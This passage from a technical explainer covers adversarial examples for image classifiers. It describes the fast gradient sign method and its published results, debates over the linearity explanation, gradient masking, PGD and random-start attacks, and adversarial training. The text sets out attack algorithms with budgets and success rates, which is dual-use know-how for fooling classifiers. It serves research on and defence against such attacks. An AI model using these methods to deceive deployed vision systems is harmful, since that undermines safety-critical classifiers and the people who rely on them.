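With two classes, this is the same step as before. With many classes, a step may raise the probability of t but raise another class's probability even more. Goodfellow and colleagues ran a related test on random noise. They added a multiple of the gradient of the chosen class's probability, without taking the gradient's sign. On CIFAR-10, one step succeeded every time for "frog" and "truck" but only 24.7% of the time for "airplane", and the average over the ten classes was 75.3%. They expected lower rates on datasets with more classes.

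Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker loses nothing by clipping the altered image to valid pixel values, because each entry has its own limits and still moves as far as they allow. Under the other two norms, clipping wastes part of the budget, which the attacker could have used to change other entries. A single pixel value cannot change by more than 1, so the single-entry step is no longer the best one when the ℓ1 budget exceeds 1.

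Rounding affects FGSM less than it affects an ℓ2 step. If ε is a whole number of colour levels, such as 8/255, the altered image can be stored in the usual 8-bit format without change. An ℓ2 step of length 0.5 on an ImageNet input changes a typical pixel value by about a third of a level, so rounding erases much of the step.

FGSM needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Checking whether the label changed takes another forward pass. In Korotkova and Katrutsa's tests on ResNet-56, FGSM took 0.15 seconds, while ten steps of a projected gradient attack with an ℓ1 budget took 1.3 seconds.

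### The original experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on several kinds of classifier. Most models in the table label handwritten digits from MNIST. A maxout network is a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Confidence is the average probability the classifier assigned to its wrong answers.

| Classifier | Images | ε | Error under FGSM | Confidence |
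|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax classifier with no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| Deep Boltzmann machine | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
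| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression misclassified only 1.6% of unaltered 3s and 7s. Because its gradient always points along w or −w, every 3 receives the same perturbation and every 7 receives its negative, apart from any clipping. To a person, the pattern doesn't look like anything that distinguishes a 3 from a 7.

Averaging twelve networks didn't help much. Perturbations computed against the whole group caused 91.1% error, and those computed against just one member caused 87.9%. The Boltzmann machine, which learns to model the images as well as label them, had an error rate of 0.88% without the attack. The radial basis function network, whose units respond only near learned centres, was wrong more than half the time under attack, but with very little confidence, compared with an average of 60.6% on unaltered images.

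These perturbations are large. On MNIST, an ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that people can still read the digits easily, since each pixel is essentially either ink or blank. Before clipping, the root mean square change in a sign step equals ε. The L-BFGS attack needed a root mean square change of only about 0.06 to cause 100% error on small MNIST networks, while FGSM used about four times as much and still failed on about a tenth of the images with the maxout network. The comparison is rough because the networks were different and FGSM limits the largest change rather than the Euclidean length. For the simplest models, 0.25 is more than necessary. Korotkova and Katrutsa found that FGSM lowered the accuracy of a ten-class logistic regression on MNIST from 92.68% to 85.56% at ε = 0.01, 16.62% at 0.05 and 0.44% at 0.1.

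The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 isn't directly comparable with the 8/255 used in later work, because Goodfellow and colleagues preprocessed the images so that their values had a standard deviation of about 0.5. Their budget is therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation.

The best-known example is an ImageNet photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet labelled the original correctly but, after a sign step with ε = 0.007, labelled it a gibbon with high confidence, as Wiyatno and colleagues describe. On GoogLeNet's input scale, 0.007 is one level of 8-bit colour, so the change is invisible. A single photograph doesn't establish how often such a small step works.

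### Results on current networks

Recent measurements on ordinarily trained networks vary widely. The CIFAR-10 results below come from Korotkova and Katrutsa, and the ResNet-50 result from *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark that uses 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and twice the budget.

| Network | Images | ε | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under FGSM |
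|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 94.37% | 50.72% |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 97.28% | 22.58% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 16/255 | not given | 50.8% |

The table doesn't show that convolutional networks withstand attacks better than transformers. The CIFAR-10 transformer's inputs have 150,528 entries, so FGSM changes 49 times as many entries as on ResNet-56. More importantly, accuracy under FGSM is a poor measure of how many images have an adversarial example within the budget. On ResNet-50, ten smaller sign steps within the same budget caused 99.6% error, compared with 49.2% for one step.

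Adversarially trained networks can behave differently. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained networks on FGSM examples and found that, early in training, accuracy under FGSM closely matches accuracy under a multi-step attack. One step is nearly as effective as several while the loss stays close to linear within the budget, as the derivation assumes. Later in training, the two accuracies can diverge, and accuracy under FGSM can even exceed accuracy on unaltered images.

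Researchers therefore usually judge such networks with stronger attacks. One of the adversarially trained ImageNet networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) is ConvNeXt-L. AutoAttack, a widely used combination of several attacks, lowers its accuracy from 78.8% on unaltered images to 60.1% at ε = 4/255.

### What FGSM is still used for

FGSM remains a common baseline. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) recommends it for teaching and simple benchmarks because it requires little computation and is easy to interpret. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses it as one of seven attacks to test a detector of altered images. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) includes resistance to FGSM as one component of a security score for medical classifiers.

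The method also works with losses other than cross-entropy. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) applies it to the image encoders of models that process both images and text, with ε from 1/255 to 8/255. The loss is the squared difference between the encoder's outputs for the original and altered images, because an encoder does not predict a class label. At δ = 0 the two outputs are identical, so the loss is at its minimum, its gradient is zero and the sign step changes nothing. Starting from a small random perturbation avoids this problem, but the printed algorithm omits this step.

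Speed matters most in adversarial training, which needs new adversarial examples for every batch of images. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same CIFAR-10 network in about 2,000 seconds with FGSM and about 7,000 seconds with a multi-step attack.

Many transfer attacks also build on the sign step. In the 2026 transfer benchmark, FGSM examples made on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 54.6% of the time and a vision transformer 11.9% of the time. The ten-step version did worse on both, at 36.5% and 7.5%, because it fitted its perturbations too closely to ResNet-50. Later methods keep the sign step but average gradients over several steps or nearby images. The best gradient-based one fooled the same transformer 68.4% of the time.

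## The argument that linear behaviour causes adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that deep networks have adversarial examples because they are extremely non-linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Their argument has four premises:

1. In a linear model, small changes add up. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction that its weight favours, and m is the average absolute weight, the score changes by ε·m·n.
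2. The ℓ∞ norm records only the largest change, so the perturbation's size stays at ε however many inputs it alters.
3. Deep networks behave almost linearly near their inputs.
4. Networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation that works on one often works on another.

If all four premises hold, an image with enough pixels has an adversarial perturbation too faint to see, and one gradient is enough to find it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still presents the linear calculation as the cleanest explanation of why adversarial examples are more than numerical accidents. Other researchers have challenged every premise except the second, which follows from the definition of the norm.

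### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues reason that a classifier should give the same output when every pixel changes by less than one colour level, because an 8-bit image can't store such a difference. In a linear classifier, though, these changes add up if they all push the score the same way.

The table gives the change in a linear score when every input moves by 8/255. For simplicity, all the weights within each row have the same absolute value. "Calculated signs" means that each input moves in the direction that increases the score, and "random signs" gives the typical change when a coin toss decides each direction.

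| Weights | Signs | 784 inputs (MNIST) | 150,528 inputs (ImageNet) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.01 | Calculated | 0.25 | 47.2 | 192-fold |
| ±0.01 | Random | 0.009 | 0.12 | 14-fold |
| ±1/√n | Calculated | 0.88 | 12.2 | 14-fold |
| ±1/√n | Random | 0.031 | 0.031 | none |

With random signs most of the changes cancel, so the total grows only with √n. With calculated signs nothing cancels.

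The rows with weights of ±1/√n reflect a correction from *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018). Networks usually start training with random weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, which keeps the spread of the scores the same for any number of inputs. The effect of an attack then grows with √n rather than n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for fully connected and convolutional networks with rectifiers at the start of training, almost regardless of their architecture. Under this correction, the effect on an ImageNet-sized input is 14 times the effect on an MNIST-sized one, rather than 192 times.

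### Evidence that deep networks are nearly linear

Network designers prefer nearly linear components because they are easier to train. Rectifiers and maxout units are made of straight pieces. Sigmoid units flatten out at both ends, but researchers tune sigmoid networks so that the units operate mostly in the steeper, straighter middle. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that the linearity that makes networks easier to train also makes them easy to fool.

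"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" plots the ten class scores of a maxout network as an image of a 4 moves along its FGSM direction. The scores followed straight pieces, and the wrong labels were stable over a wide range of ε. The straight pieces are weak evidence for the linear argument, because a maxout network is piecewise linear by construction. The stable wrong labels are stronger evidence, though from only one image, because the label would have kept switching back if misclassified inputs lay in small isolated pockets.

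The behaviour of classifiers far from their training data is also consistent with the linear explanation. A linear score becomes more extreme as the input moves further in a direction aligned with its weights. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to classifiers trained on MNIST, the maxout network gave some digit a probability above 50% for 98.35% of them. A softmax classifier with no hidden layers did so for 59.8%, and a radial basis function network for none.

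They also tried to train deep networks with quadratic units, which are less linear. Every version that resisted adversarial perturbations had a high error rate on its training data. This is consistent with a trade-off between ease of training and resistance, although better training methods might remove it.

### Why different networks make the same mistakes

In a linear model, the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches. Any sufficiently large step that has a positive dot product with the gradient of the loss will cause a misclassification, so one perturbation can fool two networks with similar gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues also suggest that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce. That would explain why different networks often give an adversarial example the same wrong label.

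To test this, they made adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and classified them with two shallow models, a softmax classifier and a radial basis function network. When the maxout network misclassified an image, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong label 54.6% of the time and the radial basis function network did so 16.0% of the time. Much of this gap arose because the two shallow models make errors at different rates. Counting only the images that the shallow model also misclassified, the softmax classifier matched the maxout network's label 84.6% of the time and the radial basis function network matched it 54.3% of the time.

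The higher agreement with the linear model supports the hypothesis, but 54.3% is also high for a model chosen as the non-linear contrast. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to the contrast model being partly linear, as it also matched the softmax classifier's label 53.6% of the time. They accept that their hypothesis doesn't explain every shared mistake.

In a larger experiment, described in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) found that perturbations from different networks have a strong shared component. They used a multi-step version of FGSM to attack ten noisy copies of each of 200 ImageNet photographs on 270 networks. For each photograph, they averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations and moved each colour value by 0.02 according to the sign of the average. This lowered the average accuracy of four other networks from 81.8% to 13.2%.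 Perturbations from ResNet-50 alone lowered it only to 63.3%, although ResNet-50 was one of the four.

The averaged perturbations resembled negatives of the objects in the photographs. People who saw only the perturbation picked the right class out of 20 about 81% of the time. In a linear classifier, the perturbation depends only on the classes, not on where the object appears in the picture. The networks therefore share directions in which they are vulnerable, but these directions vary with the content of each image, which would not happen if the networks shared one set of linear weights.

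### Tests of rival explanations

Two of the FGSM results count against other explanations. Averaging twelve maxout networks still gave an error of 91.1%, although it should have removed most adversarial examples if they came from the quirks of individual networks. The deep Boltzmann machine learns to model real images, yet its error was 97.5%, which suggests that adversarial examples don't arise because classifiers never learn what real images look like.

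A third idea, training on noisy images, gave maxout networks little protection against FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues shifted every pixel in the training images either up or down by ε at random, or by a random amount within that range. FGSM still caused error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% respectively. Training on FGSM examples instead reduced the error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%, though confidence in the network's wrong predictions remained very high.

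The last result also limits the linear explanation. A network with a hidden layer can have a flat score around each training image and still give different images different labels, which a linear classifier cannot do. Ordinary training therefore tends to produce linear behaviour in deep networks, but their architecture doesn't force it. The failures of the other ideas also don't establish that linearity is the cause. The Boltzmann machine is only one kind of generative model, and averaging twelve networks wouldn't help against any weakness they all share, linear or not.

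### Does the signal grow as well?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that a larger image gives the classifier more evidence as well as the attacker more pixels. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the original score w·x also grows in proportion to n, so the ratio between the attack's effect and the score it has to overcome stays the same.

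They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and adding a little noise to both versions. They trained a separate support vector machine, a linear classifier that tries to keep the training points far from its boundary, on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Causing them to misclassify 99% of the test digits took a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Divided by the square root of the number of pixels, both lengths come to about 0.16 per pixel, so having about fifty times as many pixels did not make the classifier easier to fool.

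Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and gives each of the 5,000 pixels on the right a weight of about 1. These pixels sum to 0 in a black half and 5,000 in a white half, so the boundary is at 2,500. Changing every pixel by ε changes the sum by 5,000ε, so the sum reaches the boundary only when ε is 0.5, which turns the right half mid-grey. A person would also consider that image borderline. The required ε would still be 0.5 with 200 × 200 pixels.

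Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reached a different result with convolutional networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying each pixel into a block, and trained networks with the same number of parameters on every size. Accuracy on unperturbed images didn't depend on image size, but vulnerability increased with it, and the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew with √n. Adversarial training weakened this growth and eventually removed it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall.

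A small example suggests why the two experiments disagree. Suppose that a classifier receives one number twice, as inputs x₁ and x₂, and that its label should be positive for (1, 1) and negative for (−1, −1). Weights of (0.5, 0.5) and (5, −4) both give scores of 1 and −1. An attacker who changes each input by at most ε can move the first classifier's score by ε, and the second's by 9ε by pushing the two copies in opposite directions. Both sets of weights classify real data equally well, but regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, favours (0.5, 0.5). Tanay and Griffin used a fairly strongly regularised classifier, while the networks whose vulnerability grew had little or no adversarial training to regularise them.

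Their objection therefore refutes the claim that linear behaviour and many inputs are sufficient by themselves to cause adversarial examples, but the ε·m·n calculation still holds. Whether adversarial examples occur depends on how much of the total weight lies in directions that contribute little to the score on real images.

### A tilted decision boundary

Tanay and Griffin explain this geometrically. In the two-input example, all real data lies on the diagonal line where x₁ = x₂. With weights (0.5, 0.5), the decision boundary crosses the diagonal at a right angle, and (1, 1) is 1.41 away from it. With weights (5, −4), the boundary crosses the diagonal at the same point but is almost parallel to it, and (1, 1) is only 0.16 from the boundary. The nearest boundary point, about (0.88, 1.10), looks much like the original input but lies off the diagonal.

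Real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. A classifier's boundary can separate them correctly and still pass very close to them, just outside that part. Random noise would still seldom move an image across it, because the noise is spread over thousands of directions.

Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt against the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class with the closer mean. Its weights point from one class mean to the other. The deviation angle is the angle between those weights and the weights of the classifier in question. If the boundary passes through the midpoint between the two means, then

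distance from a class mean to the boundary = half the distance between the means × cos(deviation angle).

For the weights (5, −4), the angle is about 84° and its cosine is 0.11, which multiplied by 1.41 gives the distance of 0.16.

Tilting the boundary reduces accuracy only slightly when the data hardly varies in the direction of the tilt. Tanay and Griffin calculate an example for Gaussian data whose variance is 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Turning the boundary from 9° to 81° towards the low-variance direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. However, a point that lies along the high-variance direction ends up about a sixth as far from the boundary as before.

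Petersen and Zech give a related condition that uses the true boundary instead of the class means. When both the classifier and the true rule are linear, an adversarial example exists for any input that lies farther from the true boundary than from the classifier's. If the angle between the two sets of weights is large, an adversarial example can exist even when the input is closer to the true boundary than to the classifier's.

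Tanay and Griffin tested whether training tilts boundaries by replacing 5% of the images in their half-black, half-white problem with pure noise, so that no classifier could do better than 2.5% error on new images. With regularisation, the deviation angle was about 3°. Without it, the classifier fitted every training image, including the noise, and the angle rose to about 87°. Barely visible perturbations with no recognisable pattern, much like those for deep networks on ImageNet, could then change its labels. On MNIST, the angle rose from about 4° to 83° as they weakened the regularisation, and test error was lowest at an intermediate angle.

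These experiments show that a linear classifier can have either weak or strong adversarial examples on the same task. Tanay and Griffin suggest that overfitting tilts the boundaries of deep networks in a similar way, but they did not test this. Adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, which is evidence against the suggestion, because the accidental features of one half should not appear in the other.

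Later work describes a way tilt can arise without overfitting. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, study two-layer networks whose training data lies in a flat subspace of the input space. Each training step changes a first-layer unit's weights by a combination of training inputs, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting values, and an attacker can exploit it. This doesn't readily explain transfer either, since two networks normally start from different random values.

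*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt. In a two-dimensional toy problem, adversarial training reduced the tilt, and training against a stronger attack reduced it further.

### Counting the linear pieces

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed an algorithm that finds every linear region of a rectifier network that a straight line between two inputs passes through. The algorithm follows the line through the first layer and marks each point where a rectifier switches on or off. Between neighbouring marks the layer's output is a straight segment, so the algorithm can repeat the process on each segment in the next layer. The result is exact, whereas sampling points along the line could miss short pieces.

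They applied it to lines from MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images to FGSM examples that the network misclassified. The lines had many pieces, whereas they would have had only one if each image and its adversarial example lay in the same linear region. The lines also had more pieces than lines of the same length in random directions. In one set of results for ordinary training, the median ratio between the two counts was 1.36, though for a quarter of the images it was 0.99 or less.

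The number of pieces would not matter if they all had nearly the same slope. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each later piece, weighting each piece by its length. The average difference was more than 250% of the original gradient. They conclude that the central assumption of the linear explanation is false.

Their test refutes a literal reading, in which an image and its adversarial example share a linear region or the gradient stays almost constant between them. But Goodfellow and colleagues described piecewise linear scores, which allow for several regions. A single-step attack can also work despite a large change in the gradient. If the new gradient is the old one plus a vector 2.5 times as long and perpendicular to the step, the gradient has changed by 250%, but the loss still rises along the step at the original rate. Something like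 this must happen often enough for FGSM to work, and all the lines in the test ended at images on which it had worked. The extra linear pieces along the FGSM direction are harder to reconcile with the linear explanation, which gives no reason to expect them.

### Linear at the scale of an attack

In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) show how a network can behave almost linearly along a step that crosses many of its linear regions. They distinguish three scales. Over very short distances, a network with rectifiers is exactly linear apart from an occasional bend. Over distances comparable to the length of the whole input, its behaviour may be very complicated. Adversarial perturbations fall between these two scales, where a step can pass many bends but each changes the gradient only slightly.

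They proved this for two-layer networks with random weights. With d inputs and an input of length √d, the score and the length of its gradient are typically both around 1. The gradient changes by much less than its own length over any step much shorter than √d, so a gradient step of moderate constant length is enough to change the sign of the score. The length of this perturbation relative to the input shrinks like 1/√d, which is 3.6% for 784 inputs and 0.26% for 150,528. The proof for rectifiers requires more hidden units than inputs, but not exponentially many.

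*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) extended the result to fully connected networks with more layers. These proofs depend on the weights being random, so they don't directly apply to networks whose weights have been changed by training. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves that certain trained networks are also vulnerable, for a different kind of data.

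Melamed and colleagues measured linearity in large, adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench. The gradient hardly changed along random directions within the usual ℓ∞ budgets. It changed more along adversarial directions, but the scores still followed their linear approximation closely in the plotted examples. The average change was nearly the same for ImageNet as for CIFAR-100, a set of 32 × 32 images, although ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many entries.

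They then used the linear approximation to decide which wrong class to attack. For each wrong class, they divided the gap between its score and the correct class's score by the length of the difference between the two classes' gradients. A class that trails by 3 points may be easier to reach than one that trails by 2, for example, if its gap closes three times as fast. On nine networks, attacks targeting the nine classes with the smallest ratios succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did. Robust accuracy was 0 to 0.07 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack, and the method ran three to five times as fast.

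None of this overturns Sotoudeh and Thakur's result for ordinary networks. They also found that networks trained for robustness had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance, so the networks in the newer test were probably more linear than usual.

### Steep and straight are different properties

Robust networks are more linear, which is consistent with linearity causing adversarial examples because a function can be straight without being steep. A function is steep if its output changes quickly, and straight if its rate of change stays the same. Adversarial training can make a network both straighter and less steep. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with different penalties and kinds of adversarial training. Whatever the method, the average size of the loss gradient almost determined how vulnerable a network was to a multi-step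 attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5% of the pixel range. At budgets that small, steepness near the image accounts for most of the vulnerability.

The description of networks as "discontinuous" also refers to their steepness. The earlier linear classifier, with 150,528 inputs and weights of ±0.01, has a straight-line graph along any direction, yet changing every colour value by one level out of 255 can move its score by 5.9. That looks like a jump to someone who sees no difference between the two images, so a linear function can be called discontinuous in this loose sense even though it is continuous.

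The two views disagree about where adversarial examples lie. Szegedy and colleagues compared them to the rational numbers, scattered everywhere in tiny pockets, while Goodfellow and colleagues expected them to fill broad regions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images for the nearest point on the decision boundary, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly with each new direction. On the ordinarily trained network, even the 50th perturbation was hard to see.

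They also tested random mixtures of these directions and found that the boundary usually stayed close in the mixed directions too, as expected for a broad region rather than isolated pockets. The distances cover only the mixtures that reached the boundary within valid pixel values, at least 40% of them for the ordinary network. But the boundary was curved, more so within these adversarial directions than within random ones, which fits the extra linear pieces that Sotoudeh and Thakur counted. Adversarial training flattened the boundary.

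## When a single gradient step overstates robustness

FGSM can fail on an image because there is no adversarial example within the perturbation budget, or because there is one but the gradient at the original image doesn't lead to it. A test that relies on FGSM alone can't distinguish these cases, so it can rate a vulnerable network as robust. Researchers call this problem gradient masking. The gradient at the input gives little or no information about where the loss is high, although adversarial examples remain nearby.

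### A loss that is flat at the input

Consider a two-class network with a single input. Suppose that changing the input by δ gives the loss

0.1 + 30·max(0, |δ| − 0.02).

The label is wrong when the probability of the correct class falls below one half, which happens when the loss exceeds 0.69.

| δ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Slope | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
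| Label | correct | correct | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The slope at the original input is zero, so FGSM changes nothing and the network appears robust. But the network misclassifies about 60% of the inputs that an attacker could reach with a budget of 0.1.

In deep networks the gradient is rarely exactly zero, but more often it follows small ripples in the loss. A ripple only 0.001 high can be steeper than the broad slope that leads to a wrong label, and the sign step then follows the ripple instead of the slope.

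Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, unintentionally produced a network of this kind. They trained Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on a mixture of ordinary images and images altered by one sign step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed close to 78%. The table shows accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255.

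| Attack | Ordinary training | Training on single-step examples |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Several small steps towards the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Several small steps that raise the loss of the correct class | 26.4% | 23.5% |

The training gave almost complete protection against one large step and practically none against several small ones.

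Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) examined the same network in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. On an ordinary Inception v3, a single step reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterated attack reached, compared with only 7% on the network trained with single-step examples. The cosine of the angle between the single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02, making them nearly orthogonal. The average length of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss hadn't become flat. Plots showed sharp curvature close to the images, as expected under the ripple explanation.

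### A random step before the gradient step

Tramèr and colleagues proposed moving away from the image at random before computing the gradient. For a random step of size α, smaller than ε, their attack is

x′ = x + α·sign(random noise)

adversarial image = x′ + (ε − α)·sign(gradient of the loss at x′).

The two steps add up to at most ε, so the result stays within the budget. The attack still needs only one gradient. In the single-input example with α = 0.05, the random step gives δ = 0.05 or −0.05, where the slope is 30. The gradient step then moves further out to 0.1 or −0.1, and the label is wrong in both cases.

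They tested the idea on 10,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16 colour levels and α set to half that budget. Every gradient step targeted the least likely class. The table gives error rates.

| Network and training | One gradient step | Random step, then gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, single-step examples | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
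| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step examples | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

On the trained Inception v3, starting with a random step worked better than starting with a gradient step, so the gradient at the image was less useful than a random direction. This wasn't true of the trained Inception ResNet v2. The random step also helped against the ordinary networks, which suggests that their loss is somewhat rough near the images too.

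### Many small steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM with a smaller step size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

1. Start at the original image, x₀ = x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image xₜ.
3. Add α times its sign.
4. Clip every colour value so that it is within ε of its original value and within the valid range. The result is xₜ₊₁.
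5. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

The iterative attacks changed each pixel value by one colour level per step. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, where ε is the perturbation budget in colour levels, so a budget of 8 levels took 10 steps. At 16 levels, the error rate of an ordinary Inception v3 was 65% under FGSM, 78% under the basic iterative method, and nearly 100% under a version of that method that targeted the least likely class.

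Small steps avoid overshooting. In the earlier example, a single step of 0.1 passed over an adversarial example at 0.05, but two steps of 0.025 reach it exactly. The basic iterative method still fails on the flat loss above because it starts where the slope is zero and never moves.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds a random start. As Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attack begins at a random point within the budget and repeats

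xₜ₊₁ = projection of (xₜ + α·sign(gradient of the loss at xₜ)).

The projection replaces a point outside the budget with the nearest point inside it. Under an ℓ∞ budget, this is the same clipping as in the basic iterative method. Under an ℓ2 budget, it shortens a perturbation longer than ε to length ε without changing its direction. (The name says "descent" because the attack descends on the negative of the loss.)

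An attacker can also restart PGD from new random points and keep the best result. On the flat loss with a budget of 0.1, 20% of random starts land on the flat part and fail. Five independent starts all fail 0.03% of the time.

Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass, so 100 steps with 20 restarts take 2,000 times as much computation as FGSM. Mądry and colleagues measured how much the extra computation strengthens attacks on networks they had trained on PGD examples. The table gives accuracy under attack, with perturbation budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

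| Attack | Gradients per image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 7 | not given | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | not given | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% | not given |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% | not given |

FGSM therefore overstated the robustness of the CIFAR-10 network by at least ten percentage points, even though its training had not used single-step examples.

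Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were very similar. The researchers conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would find much higher losses, though they accepted that isolated peaks could exist.

### Stopping when the attack goes in circles

Evaluations of defended networks often use 1,000 PGD steps per image, and most of that computation goes into images whose classification the attack never changes. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found a way to avoid much of that computation without changing the result.

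Their version of PGD starts at the original image and uses a fixed step size, so each perturbation depends only on the one before it. If a perturbation occurs twice, the attack will repeat the same sequence for ever. None of those perturbations changed the label, so the attack can stop. Cycles are common on robust images because the loss often keeps rising towards a point outside the allowed region. The attack then stays on the edge of the region and steps back and forth across the best point there. To detect repeats efficiently, the program stores a short numerical code for each perturbation instead of the perturbation itself.

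Doldo and colleagues tested 12 defended networks from RobustBench with a limit of 1,000 steps and a step size of ε/4. Robust accuracy was identical with and without the early stop.

| Images | Networks | Reduction in PGD steps |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | 42% to 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 46% to 96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | about 96% for two, under 2% for two |

On the ImageNet network ConvNeXt-L, for example, the total fell from 29.1 million steps to 2.7 million. The attack took a median of three steps on images where it could fool the network, and a median of 82 steps on the others before a cycle appeared. The method doesn't work for attacks with momentum, whose next step also depends on earlier gradients.

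Even a 1,000-step attack can overstate robustness. The PGD results were within one percentage point of those from RobustBench's ensemble of attacks for all but one of the ImageNet networks, but the gaps were up to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 7 on CIFAR-100.

### Training on FGSM examples

FGSM was fast enough to make adversarial training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised the average of the loss on the original image and the loss on its FGSM version, which they recomputed as the network changed.

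For logistic regression, this training is as good as training against the worst possible perturbation, because FGSM is exact. The attack always lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, so the loss on the altered image is

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − margin)).

For the four-input classifier at ε = 0.1, this means subtracting 0.4 from every margin. Masking can't occur because the gradient of the score is the same everywhere.

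On MNIST, FGSM training reduced a maxout network's error on unaltered test images from 0.94% to 0.84%. Goodfellow and colleagues then increased the number of units per layer from 240 to 1,600 and used the error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training. The average error over five runs fell to 0.782%, compared with 1.14% for the larger network without FGSM training.

The fall in FGSM error from 89.4% to 17.9%, mentioned earlier, came from a test with the same attack used in training. Examples made on the original network and transferred to the new one caused 19.6% error, slightly more than examples made directly on the new network. Tramèr and colleagues saw this as an early hint of masking, because an attacker who can compute the network's own gradient should do better than one who can't.

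### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues found that, after training on FGSM examples, Inception v3 classified FGSM-altered ImageNet images more accurately than unaltered ones. It classified 76.6% of unaltered images correctly, but 88.7% of images that FGSM had altered with a budget of 8/255.

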